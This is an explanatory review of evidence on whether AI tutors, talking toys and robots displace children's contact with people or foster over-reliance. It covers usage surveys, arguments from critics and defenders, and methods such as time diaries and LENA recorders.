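# Do AI learning devices displace children's contact with people? The evidence on socialisation, over-reliance and safeguards

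## The devices, and what displacement and over-reliance mean

AI learning devices are programs, toys and robots that adapt to a child or converse with one, and that families, schools and clinics use for learning or therapy. Some designs are decades old. In the 1990s, software was already choosing pupils' next algebra problems. Others became practical only with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can produce a fitting reply to almost any sentence. As these products have spread, parents, teachers and researchers have begun to worry that children will spend less time with other people. They also worry that children will rely on a device for thinking they used to do themselves or company they used to find elsewhere. Public discussion tends to treat these worries as one, but they need separate evidence because either could be right without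 the other.

### Four kinds of device

An adaptive practice program, which researchers also call an intelligent tutoring system, chooses the next exercise or hint from the child's earlier answers. MATHia, a mathematics program for secondary pupils from the US company Carnegie Learning, divides a course into small skills and keeps a running estimate of the chance that the pupil has mastered each one. The method is called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Suppose the program's estimate that a girl can add fractions is 40%. The calculation allows for a pupil with the skill getting one problem in ten wrong by mistake, and a pupil without it guessing one in five right. If she answers correctly, the new estimate is (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 75%. If she gets it wrong, the estimate falls to about 8%. The program then adds a small allowance for what she learned from the attempt and keeps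 setting fraction problems, without any conversation, until the estimate passes a threshold, usually 95%.

A chatbot tutor converses with the child, using a large language model to answer in free text or speech. Khanmigo, from the US nonprofit Khan Academy, is a well-known example. Its developers write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before anything the child types. In it, they instruct the model to act as a tutor and to ask a guiding question instead of giving the answer. The model generates its reply roughly a word at a time from those instructions and the conversation so far. A general-purpose chatbot without such a prompt will usually just solve the problem.

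Talking toys, such as Curio's soft toy Gabbo, put the same kind of model inside a stuffed animal or a small robot. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) lists their shared features as open-ended spoken dialogue, memory of earlier conversations and personalised replies. What a toy picks up depends on its design. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four toys for a US consumer group's report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One records only while the child holds down a button. Another waits for a wake word and keeps recording for ten seconds after the speaker stops. A third listens all the time, and surprised the testers by joining a nearby conversation.

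Software turns the child's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes how this works in ToyTalk, a prototype whose character the children write themselves. The model gets its instructions in a fixed order, with the safety rules before the child's description of the character. It also gets the twelve most recent messages and a machine-written summary of earlier ones. So a worry that a child mentioned ten minutes ago may reach the model only if the summary includes it.

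Social and therapy robots have a face or a body and usually a narrower job. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes TalBot, a research robot for preschoolers with language difficulties. It plays Alias, a game in which one player explains a word and the other guesses it. Earlier language robots mostly followed fixed rules and coped badly with speech that did not match a set pattern, a serious problem with children who are hard to understand. TalBot's language model instead follows a written description of the game and can often work out a mispronounced word from context. The robot can also repeat particular grammatical forms in its own speech so that the child hears them often. Its developers hypothesise that it might do this better than a human professional.

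### How many children use them

The firmest figures concern teenagers and chatbots. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in autumn 2025. They found 64% used chatbots and 54% had used them for schoolwork. Much of the schoolwork use was light. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% did a little. In 2024 Pew had found 26% using ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). That question covered only ChatGPT, so the apparent doubling may overstate the growth.

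Estimates of chatbot use among children under 13 depend heavily on whether parents or children answer. In Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, a table of parents' reports from May 2025, 15% of parents with a child of 11 or 12 said the child used a chatbot. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from a project of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, 55% of 11-year-olds said they had used one at least once. Parents' ignorance probably explains some of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because the questions differ and the publications are more than a year apart. A 2026 YouGov survey in France found that 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI every week and that only 26% of their parents realised it, according to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s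 AI use, survey finds* (2026).

Further survey evidence comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and from *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

| Ages | Measure | Share | Country and date | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | Uses a chatbot | 3% | US, May 2025 | Parents | Pew Research Center |
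| 8–10 | Uses a chatbot | 7% | US, May 2025 | Parents | Pew Research Center |
| 11–12 | Uses a chatbot | 15% | US, May 2025 | Parents | Pew Research Center |
| 9 | Has used a chatbot or AI companion | 36% | US, published October 2026 | Children | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 11 | Has used a chatbot or AI companion | 55% | US, published October 2026 | Children | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 13 | Has used a chatbot or AI companion | 73% | US, published October 2026 | Children | Youth AI Safety Institute |
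| 9–12 | Has used an AI learning tool | 31% | US, March 2026 | Children | Common Sense Media |
| 13–15 | Has used an AI learning tool | 41% | US, March 2026 | Children | Common Sense Media |
| 16–17 | Has used an AI learning tool | 47% | US, March 2026 | Children | Common Sense Media |
| 8–17 | Uses AI of any kind | 56% | UK, published May 2026 | Children | Ofcom |

The learning tools in the March 2026 survey include Khanmigo and the AI inside school apps. Many children have tried one, but only 4% named an educational product as the AI they used most, while 40% named ChatGPT. So children who learn with AI are often using a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't designed as a tutor.

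Figures for the youngest children come from parents and are harder to interpret. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reports a poll of 1,578 parents of children aged 8 or under, 29% of whom said their child had used AI for school-related learning. Pew found that only 3% of children aged 5 to 7 used chatbots, perhaps because parents in the first poll also counted practice apps. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which a combined 49% of US parents of children up to age 8 had bought an AI toy or were considering it. In the UK, *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), from the national standards body BSI, reports that 50% of parents of children up to 16 had bought an AI toy or learning device, a category that included some tablets as well as interactive robots.

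### Displacement

Contact with people gives children more than company. Small children learn to talk largely through conversational turns, exchanges in which an adult and a child respond to each other within a few seconds. An adult who knows the child can fit each reply to what the child has just said, pointed at or got wrong. Playing with other children is valuable partly because they are less accommodating than adults. A playmate may want a different game, and the two have to agree on whose turn it is and what happens to someone who cheats. Dangol and colleagues, summarising research on play, describe this as practice in cooperating, seeing another person's view and negotiating rules. Adults can also notice when something is wrong, which children do not reliably tell them. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had met something from a chatbot that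 they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

Displacement occurs when using a device reduces a child's contact with people. A lonely boy who talks to a toy every afternoon may have lost no contact, because he had little to begin with.

The idea of displacement comes from research on television. In *Television and the Child* (1958), Hilde Himmelweit, A. N. Oppenheim and Pamela Vince compared English children who had a television at home with similar children who did not, to find out which activities viewing had replaced. Time spent watching had to come from other activities, but radio and comics, which met much the same needs as television, declined more than pastimes that offered something different. Later researchers developed this into the displacement hypothesis, and its two strands, time and function, also apply to AI learning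 devices.

Time displacement happens when a child spends time with the device that they would otherwise have spent with people. Functional displacement happens when a child brings the device a question, a worry or a game that they would otherwise have brought to a person. This can happen without reducing the time they spend with people. A girl can sit beside her mother on the sofa and ask a toy about last night's bad dream. They spend as much time together as before, but her mother never hears about the dream. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* raises the same possibility, that children may tell a toy their feelings instead of a grown-up.

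Common Sense Media's survey of Americans aged 9 to 17 gives some indication of how often chatbots might displace people when children need help with schoolwork. For that help, 58% said they would turn first to a trusted adult and 23% to a chatbot. The share choosing a chatbot rose from 14% at ages 9 to 12 to 38% at ages 16 and 17. Only 5% would turn first to a chatbot about feelings and personal problems. These are preferences stated at one moment, and they don't show that children are asking people fewer questions. Some of the 23% would otherwise have used a search engine or given up.

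That last point is about the counterfactual, meaning what the child would have been doing, and with whom, without the device. In one home, a tablet that tells stories and asks questions about them might replace the twenty minutes a father used to spend reading to his daughter each night. She loses that time with him, including their talk about the pictures. In another home, the tablet might fill the hour before supper that a girl used to spend alone in her room. She loses no contact, and if her father sits down for ten minutes to see what she is doing, she gains ten. The second girl uses the tablet three times as long as the first, so looking only at minutes of use would wrongly suggest that she is the one to worry about.

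The time children spend with AI limits how much time with people it can replace. Children who had used AI on the day before the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey spent about an hour with it, so it could have replaced anywhere from none to about an hour of contact that day. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) cites a poll in which 23% of parents were likely to use AI toys instead of screen time, while 63% expected an effect on traditional play. A toy probably takes away little human contact if it replaces cartoons, but a good deal if it replaces a game with a sister. Common Sense Media says its own testing confirmed the worry about lost play. But its researchers did that testing themselves, on accounts set to children's ages, so it could not show what a child would otherwise have been doing.

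### Over-reliance

A child over-relies on a device when using it for thinking or company weakens what the child can do without it or reduces what the child seeks from people. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies and distinguished substitution for reasoning and practice from displacement of human communication. Substitution included children asking AI for a complete answer before attempting the problem, while displacement included students taking questions to the AI instead of to classmates. Over-reliance can also affect social skills. For example, a child who rehearses every quarrel with a chatbot may struggle with an unexpected one. *Lilo* (2026), which presents a chatbot for rehearsing difficult online conversations, lists over-reliance on the system and the erosion of communication skills that children develop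 independently among the risks of such tools.

The definition depends on what happens when the device is gone, and hours of use are a poor guide to that. In the March 2026 survey, 42% of children who used AI daily said a month without it would be hard, which Common Sense Media takes as a sign of dependency. That may be right, but people might say the same about any useful tool. A question about homework comes closer to measuring how children manage without AI. Of the children who used AI for homework every day, 28% had trouble starting or finishing it when they could not use AI, compared with 16% of all children who used AI for homework. But existing difficulties with homework could also lead children to use AI daily, since those who struggle to concentrate on assignments use AI for schoolwork more often.

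Heavy use, displacement and over-reliance can each occur without the other two. A nine-year-old who does ninety minutes of adaptive practice a day is a heavy user. The practice displaces no contact with people if she would have spent that time alone, and she is not over-reliant if she still works fractions on paper and asks her father when she is stuck. Displacement occurs when a younger child talks to an AI toy for ten minutes at bedtime instead of hearing a story from his mother, even if he uses the toy at no other time and asks for the story when the battery runs out. A teenager who spends five minutes a week getting a chatbot to write the first paragraph of an essay is over-reliant if he can no longer begin one himself, even if he has always written his essays alone and sees other people as much as before.

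## Three views of what the devices do to children's contact with people

Critics and defenders of AI learning devices agree that teachers are scarce and that human relationships matter for learning, but they disagree about how the devices affect children's contact with people. Critics expect that contact to shrink, while defenders expect the devices to bring help where there was none or to leave adults more time for children. Many researchers think either can happen, depending on the device's design and on who is around when the child uses it.

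### The devices displace people

Critics argue that because a child's day is finite, time with devices displaces time with people. In 2025 the US Department of Education proposed to favour AI projects when awarding grants, and asked for public comments. Many respondents argued that AI in classrooms would add to screen time and so cut the time pupils and teachers spend interacting. Some pointed out that children already average 7.5 hours a day on screens outside school. The U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) agreed that connections between students and educators matter, but left the management of screen time to families and educators and made no changes in response to the comments.

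Because the day is finite, time on a device must replace time on something else, but not necessarily time with people. At home it could easily replace time on another screen, as the 7.5 hours suggest. The argument is stronger at school, where a lesson has a fixed length and a teacher and classmates are in the room throughout. Even there, a pupil may use a program silently instead of doing a worksheet silently, with no loss of contact.

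Critics also argue that children would take questions to a machine instead of a person because the machine is easier to ask. A teacher may be busy, a classmate may laugh and a parent may want to know why the child is asking. Doucet (2026), in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, suggests that some young people may find AI more available, less judgmental or safer than the people around them. Armand Doucet, a school vice-principal, wrote the report for Education International, a global federation of education unions. He adds that the problem is likely to last because companies gain when users find a system agreeable and return to it, so they have little reason to build one that sends a child elsewhere. If he is right, children's contact with people could decline gradually without anyone deciding to reduce it.

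The critics' remaining premise is economic. Education International's *Technology, artificial intelligence and the future of the teaching profession* (2024), a resolution of the federation's world congress, warns that AI may replace some functions in schools and lead to job cuts, probably among support staff first and teachers later. Dmytro Korchevskyi, who founded a network of schools in Ukraine, argues in *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher* (2026) that teachers are scarce and expensive, while an AI model of a given ability becomes tens of times cheaper within a year. He predicts that every child will have an AI tutor, but only children whose parents can pay will have a human teacher.

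This route to displacement doesn't depend on what children do. A school could cut a teaching assistant's post because it had bought a software licence, and its pupils would lose that contact even if they hardly used the program. So far, though, this is mostly a forecast. Korchevskyi grants that school systems using AI still have a teacher present. The U.S. Department of Education agreed with commenters who praised AI's efficiencies and added "the use of AI technology to improve program outcomes" to the work its grants can favour, but that clause does not mention staffing. Unions have an interest in their members' jobs as well as in pupils, so it makes sense to check their worry against staffing figures, but that interest doesn't justify dismissing it.

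Critics say lost contact matters because children learn through relationships. The National Education Association (NEA), a US teachers' union, holds that people construct knowledge through social engagement and collaboration. *AI, Care and Social Justice*, from the London Early Years Foundation (LEYF), applies the same idea to nurseries, arguing that care and education are inseparable there and that both depend on an adult's attunement to the child. Doucet goes further, saying neuroscience has confirmed that the relationship is part of the mechanism of learning. That claim rests on research into neural synchrony, which finds that two people's brain activity can align during a real exchange. The finding fits the claim, but alignment alone doesn't show that the relationship causes the learning, or how much a child loses if a machine takes over one exchange in twenty.

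In *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026), a signed article in Education International's magazine, Arizona State University professor Punya Mishra gives a more concrete example of what could be lost. When he was in the fourth grade in New Delhi, his science teacher, Mrs Sehgal, noticed his interest in the subject and, without being asked, told his mother. He began to see himself as someone who could be a scientist, and that shaped his later choices. Mishra argues that promoters of AI tutoring treat teaching as the transfer of information, which would make a tireless machine an obvious improvement, and overlook how teachers notice things about their pupils.

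Few of these critics want a ban. The Education International resolution supports technologies that help the profession, provided that face-to-face interaction continues. NEA's president, Becky Pringle, said that AI can enhance teaching when people use it appropriately and safely (NEA, 2026). In its comments to the Department, the NEA backed the general aim but asked for a clear statement that AI is there to aid educators, not replace them. Lorenzo Alberca Garcia of the Spanish union STES-I took a stricter view at a meeting in Madrid, where he wanted to pause AI use until its effects on learning and development are known (Education International, *Education unions demand a human centred AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, Beatriz Garcia of another Spanish union, UGT, accepted AI as a support for teachers' work. Much of the critics' disagreement with defenders is therefore about whether tools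 that schools buy as a support will continue to be used that way.

### The devices add contact, or free time for it

Defenders of the devices base their case on the fact that few children have a Mrs Sehgal every year. The best known defender is Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, which markets Khanmigo to school districts. In Edutopia's interview *How AI Will Impact the Future of Teaching* (2024), he said that schools don't offer one-to-one tutoring on a large scale because nobody can afford it. Teachers with more than 30 pupils often have attention only for those who are struggling most and a few stars. On this account, most of the class has little individual contact to lose. The same reasoning applies to a child on a waiting list for speech therapy, who has no sessions for a robot to replace.

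Governments that fund AI tutoring reason similarly. The UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* calls access to tutoring "deeply unequal" and promises that the tools will complement face-to-face teaching. Khan, in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, argues that families with time and money will always find tutors, so a school ban would hurt the pupils who have no alternative.

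Eedi's *AI in Education #6*, a newsletter from an education technology company, argues most forcefully for comparing AI tutors with the teaching pupils actually get, rather than with an ideal teacher who knows every child intimately. Its author had been talking to Dan Meyer, who argues that AI should serve teachers, not replace them. Meyer stressed how much a teacher's decisions draw on knowing the pupil, including what happened in yesterday's lesson or what is going on at home. The author replied that in the UK non-specialists cover some maths classes for 11- to 14-year-olds, and that some pupils have two or three different maths teachers in a week.

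Defenders also argue that even where children have teachers, routine questions take up the teachers' time. In a fifty-minute lesson with thirty pupils, a teacher who only talked to pupils one at a time could give each 100 seconds. If checking answers and repeating explanations took twenty minutes of the lesson, a program that handled half of that work would give the teacher ten minutes to sit down with a small group that is stuck. Khan says Khanmigo is meant to give immediate feedback so that the teacher can motivate a discouraged pupil or work with a few at a time.

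Sal Khan told the newsletter When You Wonder that, before Khan Academy existed, he tutored his young cousins by phone and then began recording his lessons as videos. After about fifty videos, the cousins said they liked him better on YouTube than in person. Khan thought this was good for the relationship, because the calls no longer had to cover the maths and they could talk about the children's motivations and lives instead.

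Khan's story shows that freed time can become better contact, but he was a volunteer who could use the time as he liked. A school can enlarge its classes or fill a teacher's freed hour with other duties. The software may also create new work. Doucet cites research by the Alberta Teachers' Association in which teachers described a shift from designing lessons to reviewing and repairing what AI had produced. The defenders' argument holds only if schools give the saved time to children, which depends more on school leaders and budgets than on the program.

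The defenders' last argument is that some children will ask a machine questions they would not ask any person. A boy who has pretended for two years to understand fractions may be too ashamed to tell his teacher, but he can admit it to a chatbot. Critics also rely on the fact that a machine is easier to ask than a person, but they assume the child would otherwise have asked a teacher, a friend or a parent. Defenders assume he would have kept the question to himself. Each assumption is surely true of some children, so which side is right depends on how many children each one describes.

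Khan's own experience suggests that how easy it is to ask matters less than either side thinks. In 2024 he asked Edutopia's readers to imagine an excellent PhD student sitting at the back of a classroom and offering help. He guessed that 15% of pupils would go and ask, and that the rest wouldn't know what to ask or wouldn't care enough to have a question. By 2026 he was describing Khanmigo's first years in similar terms. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he says in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. A tutor that pupils ignore takes few questions away from teachers and frees little of their time. In the same interview Khan called investment in "the human systems" the biggest lever for improving education, a view most of his critics would accept.

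Low use may not last, and it may not apply to other products. Khan Academy has since built Khanmigo into its practice problems, where it prompts pupils to explain their thinking without waiting for them to ask. General-purpose chatbots never had the same trouble attracting children. Many more children name ChatGPT as the AI they use most than name any educational product. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher at a school that adopted Khanmigo early, told the education news site Chalkbeat that her pupils found Khanmigo frustrating, partly because it wouldn't give them the answer. As far as she can tell, more of them use AI to find answers than to learn new topics. The chatbots that children choose for themselves may therefore be the ones least likely to do what defenders hope for.

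### The effect depends on design and setting

*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, sorts tutoring models by how much human interaction each preserves. It concludes that the effectiveness of AI-led tutoring depends as much on how teachers or parents integrate it as on the quality of the software.

Researchers who study young children's toys reach a similar position. The University of Cambridge report on AI toys advises parents to play with the toy alongside their child, talk about what it says, and keep it in a shared room. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* describes a consultation of people who work in the early years, conducted through a survey, focus groups and a workshop. It found possible benefits for language but concluded that social roles such as friendship were not appropriate for a toy. This limit concerns the toy's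 role, so having a parent in the room would not make an unsuitable role acceptable.

Some pessimists also hold this view. *An AI Premortem* (2026), on Punya Mishra's blog, summarises a January 2026 report which argues that the risks of generative AI in children's education now overshadow the benefits, because AI weakens the interactions between student, teacher and content. The report also argues that this could change, and recommends "carefully titrated" use, closer to a prescription than to general access.

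Almost anyone can agree that the effect depends on circumstances. Khan, the maker of an AI tutor, told Edutopia that technology amplifies human intent. Korchevskyi, a critic of AI tutors who fears the loss of human teachers, writes that the outcome depends on whether an adult is there to guide the child. A view that both can accept may not rule anything out, because when a device reduces contact, someone can always say that the conditions were wrong.

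To make a prediction, people who hold this view have to name the conditions beforehand and state the direction of each one's effect. They could start with a brief from the SCALE Initiative, which lists what makes human tutoring work: frequent and consistent sessions, good instruction, responses to the individual student's data, and a relationship that keeps the student coming. The Initiative then asks which of these an AI model reproduces, changes or drops. A program that keeps the instruction but drops the relationship should lose the pupils who came because of the tutor. Khanmigo's low use fits that prediction, but Khan had described the low use months before the brief appeared, so it doesn't count as a test.

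SCALE's claim is also about learning, so a claim about contact needs a separate test. Researchers could randomly assign families to three groups: one given a talking toy and advice to play with it together in the living room, one given the same toy for the child to use alone, and one given no toy. They would then record how much each child talks with people over the whole day. If contact falls by about the same amount in both toy groups, the critics are right about this toy and the advice makes no difference. If contact rises in both, the defenders are right. The result supports the conditional view only if contact holds steady or rises with joint use and falls when the child plays alone. The conditional view can therefore make testable predictions, though many statements of it don't.

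Even if the prediction were confirmed, it would not settle what happens to most children. As a hypothetical example, a toy might add ten minutes of conversation a day where a parent joins in and take away five where the child plays alone. If parents in one family in five joined in, the average child would lose two minutes a day. The effect would depend on the setting, as the researchers say, but the critics would still be right about the typical home. The Cambridge advice is hard to follow for parents who bought the toy to keep a child busy while they cook, because they can't also sit down and play with it. Conditions that a manufacturer can build in, such as a chatbot that tells a stuck pupil to ask the teacher, would reach every buyer, but Doucet's point about commercial incentives gives a reason to doubt that manufacturers will build them.

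### Four questions that divide them

Critics say children lose contact with people both because they choose to use the devices instead and because schools spend money on software that could have gone to staff. These two claims need different evidence. To test the first, researchers would have to count children's conversations with people, and the questions and worries children bring to them, with and without the device. To test the second, they would have to compare staff numbers and class sizes in schools that bought the software with those in similar schools that didn't. A finding that pupils rarely open a program would be evidence against the first claim but would have almost no bearing on the second.

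Whether a device displaces contact with people depends on what the child would have had without it. Defenders usually point to present conditions, such as no tutor, an overstretched teacher or a long waiting list. Critics can reply that these conditions can change. A school that can fill a gap with software today may stop trying to hire for it, and in five years the software will have displaced a teacher the school would otherwise have hired. In *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech*, published by the National Education Union, nine UK unions accept that AI can complement human-centred education but say it cannot solve underfunding or teacher shortages. Anyone who shares the critics' fear has to compare the device both with what the child has now and with what the same money and political effort could have brought. The second comparison is much harder to make, and it can become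 as idealised as the perfect teacher that Eedi's author objected to.

Whether the loss harms children's development depends partly on whether teachers can hand routine exchanges to a machine and keep the valuable ones, as Khan assumes. Doucet writes of the teacher who notices the hesitation behind a correct answer, or the shame behind a pupil's avoidance of a task. If teachers notice such things mostly while going round the room checking sums, they will have fewer chances to do so once a machine does the checking. Little is lost if they notice them just as well in a small group, or from a program's record of who is stuck. The harm may also depend on the child's age and the amount of use. The Education International resolution links the loss of social-emotional skills to excessive use, without defining how much is excessive.

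Researchers who favour joint use and shared rooms think adults can prevent much of the harm. The SCALE Initiative asks schools to evaluate how deep a pupil's unmonitored interaction with a tool goes before they adopt it. Critics answer that adults are short of the time needed for supervision. NEU's *Education International report on AI sounds a strong note of caution* warns that the UK government's AI tutors cannot replace the relational core of teaching, and calls for measures to keep experienced teachers. Adult supervision, session limits and human review were not designed to prevent displacement through the loss of teachers. A session limit may send a child back to the people in the room, but it does not affect how many people a school employs.

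## How displacement is measured

To measure displacement, researchers need an instrument that records a child's contact with people. They also need a fair comparison, usually with other children or other days, to estimate how much contact the child would have had without the device. The instruments range from parents' diaries to small recorders that children wear in a pocket, and some can detect only one kind of displacement.

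### Diaries, logs and observers

In a time diary, a parent or an older child writes down what the child did in each part of the day and, ideally, who was there. For *The education word gap emerges by 18 months*, a study of Australian toddlers, parents listed their child's activities hour by hour. Diaries are good at detecting time displacement. If a child gets a tablet in January and "story with Dad" has disappeared from the diary by February, the entries also show what replaced it. Diaries are too coarse to detect functional displacement. An hour marked "at home with Mum" could include two hundred exchanges or five, and the entry wouldn't show that a girl sitting next to her mother had asked a toy about her nightmare. Parents may also make the day sound better than it was.

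Device logs are much more detailed, showing to the second when a child used a program and often what the child typed or said. A researcher can see which questions and worries the child brought to the device, but not whether the child would otherwise have taken them to a person, or whether a parent was sitting alongside. Sometimes a log can't show who was speaking. JMIR, a health research publisher, reported in 2026 on the University of Cambridge team's observation of 14 children with the soft toy Gabbo. The toy could not always distinguish a parent from a child when they played together.

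Logs are more useful when the same system also handles contact with people. *Brief but Impactful* (2026) followed 191 American pupils aged roughly 12 to 14 who used the MATHia software twice a week, in sessions of about 45 minutes, while human tutors joined by video call. This arrangement lets researchers compare work with the software and help from a person. Comparing pupils who got a lot of help with those who got little would still be misleading, because the tutors were told to help pupils who were idle or making little progress first. The system also can't detect questions that pupils whisper to each other.

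Classroom observers can hear even whispered exchanges. They typically watch one pupil at a time and note every few seconds whether that pupil is talking with the teacher, talking with a classmate, using the device or working alone. If they also code what the talk is about, they can detect functional displacement as it happens, for example when a boy puts his hand up, gives up waiting and types his question instead. Observers can sometimes tell why contact fell, too. *Electronic Toys Decrease the Quantity and Lexical Diversity of Spoken Language* compared play with traditional toys and with electronic ones, which were not AI toys. Children talked less with the electronic toys, and the observers noticed that the toys' own talking and music often left the children little room to speak. Observation is labour-intensive, since one person can watch only a few children for a few hours. The children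 may also behave differently because they are being watched, and classroom observation misses what happens at home.

### Feelings of connection, and who asks whom

Researchers can ask pupils how close they feel to their teachers and classmates. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, has asked whether using AI in class makes pupils feel less connected to their teacher. Such answers matter because a teacher can speak to a pupil as often as before and still seem distant. But they don't show whether pupils have shifted time or questions from people to a device. Pupils who are asked about AI's effect also have to judge how connected they would feel without it. It would be better to ask about connection without mentioning AI, and compare classes that use it with classes that don't.

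Maps of who asks whom for help are the most direct test of functional displacement. The researcher gives every pupil a list of the people and devices in the classroom and asks which ones they went to for help that week and how often. Each answer becomes an arrow on the map, and a second map some months later shows which people or devices pupils ask less often. The method relies on pupils' memory and misses help that nobody asked for, such as Mrs Sehgal's remark to Punya Mishra's mother.

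Researchers can report such a map as shares or as counts, and the choice can change the conclusion. Here is an invented class in the week before it gets a chatbot and in a week afterwards.

| Questions asked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| To the teacher | 40 | 40 |
| To classmates | 20 | 10 |
| To the chatbot | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 120 |
| Teacher's share | 67% | 33% |
| Classmates' share | 33% | 8% |

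The teacher's share of pupils' questions has halved, but pupils still ask her the same number as before. They ask their classmates ten fewer questions a week. A report that gave only shares would wrongly suggest that pupils had turned away from the teacher.

Counts alone can also mislead. Suppose the second week's topic was much harder, and without the chatbot pupils would have asked 120 questions, 80 of them to the teacher. Then the chatbot received 40 questions that would have gone to her, even though she was asked as many as the week before. Her falling share is a reason to suspect this, and a parallel class doing the same topic without a chatbot would show whether it was true.

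### Recorders that count talk

For young children, the usual instrument is LENA (Language Environment Analysis). The child wears a small recorder in the chest pocket of a vest or T-shirt for up to 16 hours. Software cuts the sound into segments of at least 0.6 seconds and puts each into one category, such as the child wearing the recorder, another child, a woman, a man, electronic sound, overlapping sound or silence. From these it estimates how many words adults spoke nearby, how many speech-like sounds the child made, and how many conversational turns the child and adults had. LENA counts a pair, such as a child's babble and a mother's reply, as one turn if the reply comes within five seconds.

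A recorder like this covers the whole day and doesn't rely on anyone's memory. It can detect time displacement, and functional displacement too if the child ends up talking less with adults. It doesn't identify what they talk about, so a question about death counts the same as a request for juice. LENA also counts only turns between the child and adults, so it misses conversations between children.

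The turn count is the weakest of LENA's main measures. *A thorough evaluation of the Language Environment Analysis (LENA) system* (Cristia, Lavechin and colleagues, 2020) compared LENA's counts with those of people who labelled short clips from 52 children's recordings without seeing the software's labels. The correlation between the two sets of counts, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly, was 0.76 for adult words and for the child's sounds, but 0.57 for turns, and 0.36 once the researchers left out clips with no turns. LENA tended to count too few turns. *Comparing Automatic and Manual Measures of Parent–Infant Conversational Turns* (Ferjan Ramírez, Hippe and Kuhl) found the opposite in 70 infants, with LENA's count well above the human one at every age from 6 to 24 months. Errors that change when a device is on can look like displacement, so they are more serious than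 errors that stay the same, which mostly make a comparison less precise.

Newer software is better at telling speakers apart. In *BabyHuBERT*, Charlot, Kunze and colleagues (2025) scored several programs on how much of each speaker's talk they found and how much of what they found was right. Their own program averaged 66.9%, compared with 40.8% for LENA and 69.8% for a second human listener. For the speech of other children, it scored 56.1% and LENA scored 28.5%, so day-long studies of talk between children are becoming practical.

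### Screens and talk in 220 Australian families

Brushe, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk*, used LENA recorders to study how screens relate to talk at home. None of the devices was an AI learning device. The 220 families chose ordinary days at home, without childcare, and recorded for 16 hours when the child was 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months old. Whenever LENA flagged electronic sound, researchers listened to that stretch and used the parents' activity diary to help decide whether it came from a screen or from something else, such as a music player or a microwave.

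They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much talk changes with each extra minute of screen time. The adjusted version accounts for the child's sex and age, the mother's education, the main carer's psychological distress, how often the family did things like singing together, and the number of other children at home. At 36 months, each extra minute was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer sounds from the child and 1.1 fewer conversational turns.

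Children of that age averaged 172 minutes of screen time a day. Multiplying the per-minute figures by 172 gives 1,135 words, 843 sounds and 189 turns. The published totals are 1,139, 843 and 194, which differ slightly because the per-minute figures are rounded. The 194 turns are about a quarter of the 734 that an average three-year-old in the study had in a day, while the 1,139 words are about 7% of the adult words such a child heard. These totals are the middle of a range, although the Telethon Kids Institute, where Brushe works, announced that children could be missing "up to" these amounts. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone could have shifted the estimate, runs from about 260 to 2,010 words and from about 140 to 240 turns.

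The multiplication is correct, but it shows how much talk children lose to screens only if the screens caused the difference. A father who has been up all night with a baby might talk less to his three-year-old the next day and put on more cartoons. Turning the cartoons off would not make him less tired, so most of the missing talk would not return. The adjustment for distress helps account for families who are struggling in general, but not for how one particular day went. Less talk could also lead to more screen time, if parents switch on a screen when a conversation has already died down. The calculation also depends on every minute of screen time reducing talk by the same amount, but Brushe and colleagues point out that talk may fall only after screen time passes some threshold.

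The results for turns also depend heavily on the adjustments.

| Child's age | Average screen time (minutes) | Average turns | Change in turns per extra minute, unadjusted | Change in turns per extra minute, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 88 | 369 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 18 months | 118 | 541 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 24 months | 147 | 709 | −0.02 | −0.4 |
| 30 months | 166 | 750 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
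| 36 months | 172 | 734 | +0.2 | −1.1 |

Before adjustment, there was no detectable fall in turns from 24 months on. Brushe and colleagues conclude that differences between families had hidden the link. The children's age probably helped hide it too, because older children both talk more and watch more. An association that appears only after adjustment can still be real, but how far it can be trusted depends on which factors were adjusted for.

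Part of the fall may also come from how the software counts speech. According to LENA's help page *Adult Words*, it does not count words in overlapping sound. If a mother chats about a cartoon while it is playing, the software may therefore miss some of her words and turns, even though her child heard them.

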